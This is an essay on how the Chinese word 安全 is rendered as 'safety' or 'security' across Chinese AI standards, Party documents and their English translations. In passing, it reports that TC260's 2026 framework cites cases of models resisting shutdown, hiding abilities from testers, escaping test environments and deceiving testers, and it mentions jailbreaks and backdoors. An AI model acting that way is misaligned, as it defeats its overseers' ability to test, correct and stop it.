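# Safety or security: reading the word 安全 (anquan) in Chinese AI policy

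## One Chinese word for two English ones

安全 (anquan) is an ordinary Chinese word for being free from danger, and it covers both "safety" and "security" in English. Officials, companies and researchers in China write a great deal about 人工智能安全 (rengong zhineng anquan), the anquan of artificial intelligence, by which they may mean accidents, misuse, hacking, political content, national security or several of these. A translator usually has to choose one of the two English words, and that choice can make the text more specific than the author intended.

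The title of one Chinese standard illustrates the difficulty. In April 2025 China issued a national standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its full Chinese title, 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, contains 安全 twice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, gives the English title as "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". The first anquan becomes the "security" in "Cybersecurity" and the second becomes "Safety", so the English doesn't show that the Chinese uses the same word in both places.

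The first anquan was easy to translate because it is part of 网络安全 (wangluo anquan), which everyone translates as "cybersecurity". The term appears because the committee behind the standard, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), puts the same label on its companion standards. The second anquan is not part of a phrase with a settled translation, so CSET's translators had to choose. They chose "safety", although the Chinese document's own English title uses "security".

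### How compounds narrow the word

Many Chinese technical terms consist of a noun followed by anquan. Most have a settled English equivalent, so translators don't have to choose between "safety" and "security".

| Chinese | Pinyin | First part means | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 网络安全 | wangluo anquan | network | cybersecurity |
| 数据安全 | shuju anquan | data | data security |
| 国家安全 | guojia anquan | state, nation | national security |
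| 食品安全 | shipin anquan | food | food safety |
| 生物安全 | shengwu anquan | living things | biosafety and biosecurity |
| 内容安全 | neirong anquan | content | content security |

The English word for 安全 depends on the noun in front of it. It tends to be "security" when the noun names something that needs protecting, such as data, a network or the state, and "safety" when the noun names something that might do harm, as food may harm the person who eats it. The Chinese grammar is the same in both cases, but Chinese readers know which meaning is intended because they know what people worry about with food and with data.

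With 生物安全 both worries are real. A laboratory can let a germ escape by accident, and a terrorist can release one on purpose. English-speaking biologists call protection against the first "biosafety" and against the second "biosecurity". The Communist Party's translators, faced with the single Chinese term in a major decision of July 2024, simply wrote out both English words, as Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, shows in his reading of the official English version. (Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.)

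内容安全 is the compound most likely to mislead, because "content security" sounds in English like protecting files from thieves. In Chinese policy, it means keeping illegal or politically unwelcome material out of what a service publishes or a model generates. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, describes a joint test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by the company Ant Group and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. The testers found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and labelled this a "new type of content security risk", although no one had broken into anything. English translations vary, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists "content safety" among the things CAICT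 tests.

A familiar compound can affect how anquan is translated without anyone remarking on it. The Chinese titles collected by CSET (2025) show that two of the companion standards to the 2025 text end with the same four characters, 安全规范 (anquan guifan), "anquan specifications". In the English text of the Standardization Administration of China standard, the phrase becomes "Safety Specifications" in the title on data annotation (the labelling of examples for a model to learn from) and "Security Specifications" in the title on training data. The most likely reason is the word just before anquan. In the training data title, that word is 数据, "data", which forms the familiar compound 数据安全, "data security". In the annotation title it is 标注, "annotation", and "annotation anquan" has no fixed English equivalent.

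### Why 人工智能安全 gets no such help

When anquan follows "artificial intelligence", it can mean either safety or security. The AI system may be the thing that does harm, as in food safety, or the thing that needs protecting, as in data security. In a third reading, AI is a tool for making something else secure.

CAICT has used all three. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), produced by a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, contains excerpts from the academy's white paper on AI anquan. CAICT's project team put three tasks under that heading: reducing the risks that come from immature technology and malicious use, promoting AI in cybersecurity and public safety work, and building a management system so that AI develops steadily. The white paper sorts the risks into six categories: cybersecurity, data, algorithms, information, society and the nation. Structural unemployment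 falls under society, while military uses of AI and its use in shaping public opinion fall under the nation. DigiChina's translators wrote "AI security" for the whole. English readers may not expect that phrase to include job losses, but the Chinese term is broad enough to cover them.

The range has since grown. In September 2026 TC260 published the third version of its main guidance document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in Chinese and English together. One heading in it is 模型安全风险 (moxing anquan fengxian), "model anquan risks", and the drafters put four items beneath it:

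- a model states things that are false (the fault known as hallucination);
- its built-in safeguards are unreliable;
- attackers slip it malicious instructions or tamper with its weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model;
- it departs from what its makers expected, for instance by deceiving the people who test it.

An English-speaking engineer would call the first a safety or reliability problem and the third a security problem, and would probably send them to different teams. Further on, the document covers robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, foreign governments that cut off the supply of chips, and loss of human control over AI. All of these fall under 人工智能安全. The headings of the official English version almost always use "safety", even though a cybersecurity committee wrote the document. China Daily's *Safety framework covering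 AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government released it at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week.

CAICT's phrase appeared in English as "AI security" in 2019, and TC260's appeared as "AI safety" in 2026. The Chinese phrase was the same, and both documents substantially cover both safety and security topics. The different English titles therefore don't show that Chinese officials had moved from one subject to the other.

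### English has more than one dividing line

The line between the two English words is also unsettled, so a translator has to do more than work out which side of it a Chinese passage falls on. Writers in English broadly agree that AI safety means preventing harm that AI systems cause, and that AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and theft. They disagree about which term covers deliberate misuse, where the system works as built and a person uses it to do harm.

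Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, puts misuse under safety. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines safety as protection against the broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, "such as accidents and misuse", and security as preventing the systems themselves "from being attacked and compromised". Examples of security are the cybersecurity of model weights and the physical security of the buildings where developers work.

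CSET's translators distinguish the two words differently. In a note to the Standardization Administration of China standard, they describe safety as preventing accidents or unforeseen problems, and security as preventing "deliberate abuse or sabotage".

Suppose a person uses a model to design a pathogen. Concordia AI's definitions depend on whether the AI system causes the harm or suffers it. Under them, this is a safety matter, because the model was misused to cause harm rather than attacked or stolen. CSET's definitions depend on whether anybody intended the harm, so under them the same case is a security matter.

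The two agree if the story changes slightly. If a model built for drug discovery proposes a dangerous organism to a chemist who didn't want one, that is an accident, and both would call it a safety problem. If a thief copies a model's weights from a company's servers, both would call it a security problem. If the thief then designs a pathogen with the stolen copy, they still agree about the theft but disagree about the pathogen design.

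Concordia AI acknowledges that some safety topics "can also be considered AI security issues". Its first example is the misuse of advanced models for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons, so it would classify the pathogen case as safety while accepting that others may reasonably call it security. It also includes a model's robustness against adversarial attacks, which use inputs crafted to make the model fail. This overlap is reasonable, since a person who tricks a model into helping with a weapon is both attacking the system and misusing it.

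CSET's rule for choosing between the two words affects the wording of its translation of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 forerunner of the 2025 standard. The translation uses "safety" almost throughout, for requirements, assessments and levels. One sentence, however, tells companies to watch for models that might deceive humans or copy themselves, and to focus on "security risks" such as the use of AI to write malware or to create biological or chemical weapons. The switch follows CSET's rule exactly, but a reader who did not know the rule might think the Chinese drafters had changed the subject.

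English usage also changes with politics. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, worried in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that the new name might come with a dangerous narrowing of focus. The group explains security as protection against an adversary, which is close to CSET's distinction. It also says English is one of the few languages that separate the two ideas, which counts against seeing the single Chinese word as peculiar or evasive.

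### Who writes about anquan

Four Chinese bodies produce most of the documents that a reader in this field will meet.

The Communist Party leadership sets the overall direction, above all in the decisions of its plenums, the full meetings of the Central Committee held once or twice a year. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI ranks these decisions among the most authoritative evidence of what leaders think. The July 2024 decision included a call for oversight of AI anquan.

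The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet and public AI services, and has led work on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of those rules, while worries about privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a secondary role.

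TC260 works under the CAC and writes most of the technical standards on AI anquan. In March 2026 it set up a working group on the subject, led by the director of the Shanghai AI Lab. The vice-chairs come from CAICT and the national cyber emergency response team, as well as a Ministry of Public Security research institute and a centre that evaluates IT security. Concordia AI calls the new group an AI Safety Working Group, but the emerging-technology group that previously handled the work had "security" in its English name.

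CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, publishes research and tests Chinese models. In February 2026 it expanded its benchmark to cover frontier AI risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as deception and loss of control.

### "Development and security"

All four work within a formula that the Party applies well beyond AI, 发展和安全 (fazhan he anquan), usually translated as "development and security". The Party presents the two as goals that officials must pursue together. Anquan has its widest meaning in this pairing. It includes the security of the state and of the economy, and whatever people mean by AI safety is at most a part of it.

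The formula appears near the start of the 2026 framework, in a long sentence that uses anquan five times, in senses ranging from relations between states to the quality of a product. The sentence begins with a common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable 安全观 (anquan guan), or "security outlook", which is the language of Chinese diplomacy. It then calls for equal weight on development and anquan, mentions the anquan risks of AI and the anquan responsibilities of the parties involved, and ends with an AI ecosystem that is 安全, reliable, fair and transparent, where the natural English is "safe".

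"Equal weight" also needs some qualification, because TC260's next clause names the promotion of AI innovation and development as the first priority. This fits Sheehan and Singer's assessment that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, both in what it says and in what it does. Sheehan notes that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often quote an older Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The saying makes sense only if anquan means the strength and safety of the country rather than the prevention of accidents with AI models.

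English translations of the pair also vary. Sheehan uses "security" when he quotes the saying, but he and Singer write of China's "development and safety imperatives" when they discuss AI policy. In February 2025 China launched a body that describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI development and anquan research network". Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives its English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which translates anquan as "safety" and puts it before "development".

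## Working out which sense a document means

Anquan is written the same way in every sense, so a reader has to work out the meaning from the surrounding text. Seven checks help, and their order matters mainly because readers are most tempted to start with the English version. Once they have seen "safety" or "security" there, they tend to read the rest of the document in that sense.

1. Find the Chinese text. English writers often give one document several names, and the Chinese title shows what they were all translating. It rarely settles the sense.
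2. Look at the compound. A fixed term such as 数据安全, "data security", mostly answers the question. 人工智能安全 leaves it open.
3. Note who issued the document. The issuer's usual business gives a first guess, and sometimes a bad one: a cybersecurity committee wrote China's fullest official list of AI risks, robots that injure people included.
4. See what stands next to the phrase. Officials who write lists tend to put like with like. Neighbours are good at ruling a sense out and weaker at choosing among the senses that remain.
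5. Read the list of risks and measures. This is the best evidence, because it shows what the drafters themselves put under the word. A long list doesn't show which items worry them most, and many high-level texts have no list at all.
6. Read official commentary, such as explainers and interviews with drafters. Commentators often dwell on the part that concerns their own office, and a newspaper article carries less authority than the text it explains.
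7. Compare the official English version, if one exists. It shows which English word the issuer was willing to publish, and little more than that.

### Twelve characters from the Third Plenum

It is hard to tell which sense of anquan the Party leadership meant in the decision it adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024, because the decision has only one clause on AI anquan, twelve characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu). The Party's official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

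The official translators made safety the purpose of the system, while Sheehan kept AI safety as what officials will supervise. He also showed that 监管 (jianguan), the Chinese word for oversight, can mean regulation, which is a stronger promise. But both translations use "safety", so comparing them doesn't help determine which sense of anquan is meant.

The compound allows either sense, and the issuer, the Party's Central Committee, deals with all areas of policy, so Sheehan looked at where the clause appears. It falls in a large section on national security risks, in a subsection that the official English calls "public security governance". Much of that subsection concerns emergencies, though the English title may suggest policing. The Party calls for better disaster prevention and relief, then covers food and drug safety, followed by monitoring and early warning for biosafety and biosecurity.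 The AI clause comes straight after the next item, a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system.

Sheehan concluded from this that the risks in question appear to be large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. Sheehan also concluded that the clause is not about the content that generative AI produces, which the Party mentions briefly in a different section.

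The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger, because the drafters would have had little reason to deal with online content elsewhere if they had wanted this clause to cover it. The first conclusion is less certain. The nearest provision to the clause is about cybersecurity, and that placement fits a clause about attacks on AI systems as well as one about accidents. Sheehan himself calls the cybersecurity provision vague.

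Sheehan called the official commentary a mixed picture. The explainer that accompanied the decision referred to AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but didn't mention frontier AI risks. Lost jobs are hard to compare to an earthquake, so the explainer counts somewhat against the disaster reading. A later article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, supports that reading. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", in Sheehan's translation. The article is more specific than the explainer but has less authority.

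Later texts allow a further check. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China ranked this among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document until then. The wording resembles the plenum's language on epidemics and disasters, which fits Sheehan's reading.

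In September 2025, TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for companies. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover three types of incident: content security, data security and cyberattacks. They don't mention loss of control. Sheehan had good reason to read the 2024 clause as excluding content, but these guidelines, written under a similar heading, include it. His argument holds for the clause but doesn't extend to everything officials later developed around it.

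By late 2026 the extreme risks were explicit. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework repeats the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response in a principle on keeping AI under human control. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. These texts make the disaster reading easier to believe, but they date from two years after the plenum, so they are weak evidence of what its drafters meant.

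### One framework in two languages

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is easier to check because the committee publishes its own English text. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, notes that the CAC attached English texts to its announcements of both earlier versions.

The table pairs phrases from the Chinese text of 3.0 with the committee's English. The English for the title and the heading comes from 3.0. The English for phrases in the running text comes from matching phrases in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024).

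| Chinese in version 3.0 | TC260's English | English taken from |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全治理框架 | AI **Safety** Governance Framework | 3.0 |
| 共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观 | common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable **security** | 1.0 |
| 发展和安全并重 | equal emphasis on development and **security** | 1.0 |
| 内生安全风险 | inherent **safety** risks | 3.0 |
| 供应链安全风险 | risks of supply chain **security** | 1.0 |
| 安全、可靠、公平、透明 | **safe**, reliable, equitable, and transparent | 1.0 |

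Translators use "security" where the Chinese is a set phrase from diplomacy or Party doctrine, or a compound with a settled translation, and "safety" where anquan describes AI itself. These choices are sensible, but they hide some of the content. The word translated as "inherent", 内生 (neisheng), means arising from within, and 3.0 lists poisoned training data, stolen model weights and backdoors in computing equipment under "inherent safety risks", though all three would be called security problems in English.

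Counting how often the English uses "safety" and "security" can suggest a different sense depending on whether you count the headings or the full text. In the table of contents of version 3.0, anquan occurs 21 times in the Chinese, and the English uses "safety" every time. In the English of version 1.0's chapter on risks, "security" occurs 16 times and "safety" only seven. Four of those seven are in headings or the opening sentence, and the other three concern content, people's lives and property, and personal safety. The chapter uses "security" for data collection, computing infrastructure, the economy and the nation.

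The official English is too inconsistent to support fine distinctions. Version 1.0 uses "Safety and security risks" in one heading and only "safety risks" in others, for what seems to be the same thing. In the contents of 3.0, the Chinese word 衍生 (yansheng) becomes "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. Since the translation of one word varies within a single table of contents, a reader shouldn't attach much weight to the translators' choice between "safety" and "security".

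The lists of risks are more informative, since they changed while the title stayed the same. Version 1.0 had two groups of risks, those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. In 2025 the drafters added a third group for wider effects, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this addition.

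Loss of control also moved between versions. The 2024 version lists it last among the ethical risks, as something that might happen "in the future". The 2025 version includes it in the governing principles. Version 3.0 keeps it there and has a box on reported cases in which models refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

A smaller change appears under the heading "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety", which is the same in both versions. In 2024 the drafters promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 list adds 人类生存发展 (renlei shengcun fazhan), "human survival and development". The anquan that officials promise to ensure is now broader, but readers can't tell this from the Chinese word or its English translation.

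Commentary on 3.0 gives a narrower impression than the text. The release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two bodies that helped to write the framework: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. CNR's report on the framework's main points, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), quotes officials from both. Wang Zhiwei of the support centre spoke of gaps in testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the academy described how companies, outside testers and regulators would share the work of assessment. Neither mentioned loss of control in the remarks quoted, and someone who read only those remarks would take 3.0 for a document about data and compliance. A legal scholar whom China Daily quoted that week focused on AI agents instead.

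Other English writers have not always followed TC260's title. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a news item on version 1.0, uses "AI safety governance framework" in its headline and "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" in its summary. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) kept "safety". For version 2.0, CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security" throughout, but it also contains the stray words "ChatGPT said:", so a chatbot may well have chosen the term. Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) uses "Safety" in the name, but its link to an earlier story uses "security governance framework". All these names refer to one series of documents, and searching for the Chinese title avoids the confusion.

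### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

The formula 安全、可靠、可控 (anquan, kekao, kekong) is harder to interpret because officials repeat it in many settings and seldom explain it. Sheehan translates it as "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". He writes that senior leaders had used it for years, and that the context suggested they were thinking more about the country's security and control of its own AI than about whether the systems were technically safe.

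The word 可控, "controllable", causes much of the difficulty because it doesn't indicate who is in control. A country controls its AI if no foreign supplier can cut it off. People control an AI system if it does what they tell it and stops when they tell it to. Anquan is closer to "secure" in the first case and to "safe" in the second.

Both ideas came up at the Politburo session of April 2025. Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, which is control in the national sense. But the formula itself came with the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, where the technical sense fits better.

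The meaning is less clear in an essay that Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published in *Qiushi* the same month. Chen wanted stronger risk assessment so that new technologies would be "anquan, reliable and controllable". In the same paragraph, he accused advanced nations of maliciously blocking countries that are catching up, and warned that AI could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power. Concordia AI took the phrase as a sign that he was concerned about loss of control. That is possible, but the phrase predates most official interest in loss of control, and the accusation about foreign blockades supports the national-security reading at least as well. Concordia AI itself uses "safe/secure" in its summary of the essay but only "safe" in its comment on it.

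The best clue is whether a document says who should control AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023, includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and the 2026 framework uses nearly the same words. The meaning is clear in both passages. Where an official uses only the three adjectives, the surrounding sentences may favour one reading but often allow both.

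### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20, which covers AI. Under this article, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and what Concordia AI translates as "safety/security oversight". The state will also promote using AI to manage cybersecurity.

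The usual checks give little help here. The title of the law and the provision on using AI for cyber defence suggest protection against hacking, but the mentions of ethics and risk evaluation, which are closer to the phrase, suggest something broader. The article is in a chapter on support for cybersecurity, which sets out general tasks for the state. Concordia AI found no new binding duties for developers in the article and no specific risks, not even the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Without a list of risks or duties, a reader can't tell whether the oversight concerns accidents, attacks, content or all of them. The legislators may not have chosen among these, and an official who later writes detailed rules under the article could choose any of them.

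## Choosing the English word: what translators and analysts do

A translator has to write something for anquan even when it is unclear whether the word means safety or security. Translators and analysts of Chinese AI policy use six methods, and most use more than one.

| Method | Who uses it | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One English word by default, with a note | CSET, for the generative AI standard | Readers can usually tell that the same Chinese word recurs | Readers who skip the note take the word at face value |
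| A choice case by case | CSET, for a draft AI law | Each sentence reads naturally | The translator's interpretation looks like the drafters' own distinction |
| "Safety/security" | ChinAI, Concordia AI, Carnegie | Readers see that the sense is open | It is clumsy, and it offers only two senses |
| "Safety and security" | CSET, for a draft on training data | Neither sense drops out | It asserts that the drafters meant both |
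| The Chinese in brackets | CSET and others, now and then | Readers can check the term and search for it | It explains nothing to a reader without Chinese |
| The issuer's own English | Carnegie, for official titles | Everyone uses the same name | The issuer may have chosen the word carelessly |

### CSET's changing default

Etcetera Language Group produced all the CSET translations discussed here, and one editor, Ben Murphy, checked them, but their treatment of anquan still differs from one document to the next.

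The English translation of a white paper on standards for AI anquan by the China Electronics Standardization Institute (2019), a think tank under the industry ministry, uses "security" by default. The translators explain in a note that they thought "security" suited most of the text and used it wherever the choice was debatable. Xi Jinping's call for AI that is anquan, reliable and controllable therefore became a call for its "security, reliability, and control". The preface mentions risks to ethics, personal safety and privacy as well as cybersecurity, so another translator might have made "safety" the default.

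*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a draft law proposed by legal scholars. Its translators chose between "safety" and "security" for 安全 "on a case-by-case basis". In Article 4 the state assures the "safety" of AI. In Article 8 developers, providers and users must protect "AI security", and in Article 9 developers and providers must assess "safety risks". An English-speaking lawyer could easily conclude that the state and the companies have different duties.

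The surrounding text explains some of these choices. Article 8 goes on to forbid harm to national security, and the "algorithmic security" of Article 25 follows "cybersecurity" and "data security" in a list. The translation of Article 18 is harder to defend. The article concerns China's independence in key technologies, so "security" would fit better than "safety" in the translators' phrase "independent controllability, safety, and efficiency".

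### Testing "safety" on the generative AI standard

CSET translates 安全 as "safety" by default in China's rules on generative AI services. It first translated the rules in November 2023, working from TC260's draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The drafters' own English title began "Basic security requirements", but the translators explained in a note that they chose "safety" because the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. They repeated this note word for word for the version that TC260 issued in February 2024 as technical guidance (TC260-003), and again in May 2026 for the final national standard.

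An appendix on the main risks of training data and generated content makes it possible to test that reason. In the final version, the Standardization Administration of China lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
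- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to health;
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate content and content that is no help to the user.

The last two and harm to health are safety problems in the ordinary English sense. Much of the rest is content that the state forbids or that someone could sue over, and neither English word describes it well. CSET's distinction between accident and intent doesn't help classify this content either. Under that distinction, a model's praise of separatism is a "safety" problem if it comes in reply to an innocent question, because it is unforeseen, but a "security" problem if a user set out to provoke it. The drafters object to the content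 whoever intended it, and they dealt with both cases. Models must refuse questions that obviously try to draw out illegal material, and under the 2024 TC260 version a company had to take measures such as suspending service to a user who entered such material three times in a row or five times in a day.

CSET's own staff have described the standard in much the same way. In an overview of these translations, they write that the May 2024 draft addresses some cybersecurity concerns but "primarily focuses on" content the Communist Party finds objectionable (CSET, 2025). That description is fair, and it is hard to reconcile with a translator's note about accidents.

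The testing methods also put more weight on political and discriminatory content, the first two groups of risks. The Standardization Administration of China asks companies to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords that covers the 17 risks in these groups. Companies also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of those 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others.

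The limit on bad training data shows how "safety" can mislead. Under the heading "Data Source Safety", a company must sample a source before collecting from it and check the data again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. That phrase refers mainly to the 29 risks in the first four groups, whereas an engineer who saw only the heading might expect a rule about poisoned data. The other two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful content, don't count towards the 5%, although they are among the closest to what an English-speaking engineer would call a safety failure.

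The sentence in TC260-003 about malware and biological or chemical weapons, where CSET switched to "security risks", was not in the 2023 draft, and the national standard omits it. Someone who searched CSET's translation of TC260-003 for "safety" to learn what Chinese regulators thought about frontier AI risks would have found mostly rules on content, while the sentence on weapons used "security".

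Protection against attack, by contrast, took up more space with each version. The 2023 draft's chapter on safety measures had no requirement on attacks. In February 2024 TC260 added monitoring for malicious inputs, code audits and checks on the chip and software supply chain. The final standard also includes a check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. CSET's translators mostly use "security" in these passages. They wrote in a note that they translate 安全 as "safety" "in most cases". That is still true if one counts the uses of the word, but it describes the final standard less well than the draft they wrote the note for.

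The exceptions aren't consistent. The final standard requires the computers that train a model to be kept separate from those that run it. This requirement appears under "Model Environment Security" in the body and "Model Environment Safety" in the appendix. In the 2024 translation, sellers of training data had to vouch for its "source, quality, and security". The translation of the final text has "source, quality, and safety", though nothing suggests that the Chinese requirement changed.

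### "Safety and security"

CSET took a different approach in November 2025, when it translated a draft companion standard on training data. The translators explained that anquan covers protection from accidental and deliberate harm. They said they would choose among "safety", "security", "safety and security" and "safety or security" at their discretion, and they mostly used "safety and security".

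This suits the document as a whole. The Standardization Administration of China states in the draft that the anquan of training data involves both the data and the AI services built on it. The data can be leaked, stolen or poisoned, and bad content in it can affect what the service produces. In its summary, CSET also warns readers that the term here includes censorship, and this warning is more useful than either English word.

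Translating 安全 as "safety and security" can suggest two activities where the Chinese, which uses one word, may mean only one. A compliance officer who reads "safety and security monitoring", for example, might look for two sets of rules. The translators avoid this problem when they use "safety or security risk content" for material containing any of 29 listed risks, but that phrase is very awkward English.

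The title of this draft is also evidence against any firm rule about compounds. CSET translated it as "Safety Specifications" in November 2025 and as "Security Specifications" six months later, when the same title appeared in the final generative AI standard. The familiar phrase "data security" may have influenced the second translation, but it evidently didn't determine the first.

### DigiChina's unexplained choices

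DigiChina's translations show how the English can switch between "safety" and "security" without a note to explain why. In DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, who also writes ChinAI, used the heading "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". "Safety" fits the passage below it, which is about automated decisions with consequences that designers can't foresee. But the same passage also describes the public weighing the "security benefits" of AI against its harms, and liability rules that serve "security assurance requirements".

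Eight months later, DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) took the opposite default, using "security" almost everywhere. The CAICT white paper begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942, and then turns to the Asilomar principles of 2017, a set of guidelines for beneficial AI. Most English writers would describe both as landmarks in thinking about AI safety, but in the translation they are part of a long effort to make AI "more secure and ethical". The translation also uses "public security" in one paragraph and "public safety" in the next for what looks like the same field of work. Readers who know China associate "public security" with the police.

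Neither translation has a note on anquan or states a DigiChina policy on translating it. The two white papers come from different institutes and cover different topics, which may explain part of the change. A reader can't tell how much of it came from the translators' habits.

### The slash and its limits

Sheehan gives the clearest rule for the slash. He writes "safety/security" when anquan is ambiguous and picks one word when the context makes the meaning clear. His article shows that the rule is hard to follow. He uses the slash for the "safety/security evaluations" that the CAC required under its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, then explains that they were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed on people's rights. The context therefore made the meaning clear, but English has no single word for it, and a reader who sees only the slash will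 assume that the Chinese was unclear.

Concordia AI's rule covers only the phrase 人工智能安全, which *The State of AI Safety in China* translates as "AI safety/security" when it is ambiguous. Concordia AI also set the report's scope in advance, leaving out autonomous weapons and most of AI security but keeping misuse and adversarial attacks. This decision matters more than the choice of translation. When Concordia AI counted Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, it selected them by what the researchers had studied, so the translation of anquan in a title did not affect the count. It found nearly 15 papers a month over six months, compared with about six a month before that.

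Its later practice is looser. "Safety" stands alone in the title of the 2026 edition of the report and in the headline on version 3.0 of TC260's framework, both in the archive of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The wording varies within the newsletter itself. *AI Safety in China #26* lists TC260's priorities for 2026 as "AI application security classification and grading", "Agent safety" and "AI safety guardrails", among others. Another 2026 issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, describes a 90-page TC260 report on the "safety and security" of agents. These differences in wording don't show that TC260 treats agents as a safety matter and applications as a security matter.

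ChinAI uses the slash mainly in titles and categories. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding writes "AI security risks" when discussing research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and "AI Safety benchmark" for CAICT's tests. In his later issue on the 2026 evaluations, all five test categories have the slash, including "AI internal safety/security" and "AI infrastructure safety/security".

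That issue also shows how little the slash conveys. ChinAI reports that CAICT's "safety/security evaluations" of 15 code-writing models in July 2025 rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. The danger could be that the models write malware for criminals or faulty programs for honest users, and the reader has to look at the individual tests to find out. The slash also leaves out content security, which is often what a Chinese regulator has in mind.

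### Brackets and official titles

Putting the Chinese term in brackets mainly helps readers search. Alex Colville does this in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), where he draws on the generative AI standard to question whether Chinese and Western views are converging. He writes "AI safety" followed by 人工智能安全, so a reader can copy the phrase and find the documents he is referring to, but still needs him to explain what it means.

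Translators also have to get the Chinese characters right. In its translation of the 2023 draft, CSET glossed "corpus safety", the anquan of training text, as 语料安全. The translation of the 2024 version gives 预料安全, which has a different first character and means something like "expectation safety". A search for 预料安全 would miss the rest of the literature.

Official English wording is most useful for names and is a weaker guide to meaning. Sheehan and Singer use TC260's own English title for its framework, which has "Safety", and so avoid adding another name to the several already in circulation. For the generative AI standard, CSET had good reason to doubt the drafters' choice of "security", but it gave their title in the note so that readers could match the two names.

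### One sentence, four ways

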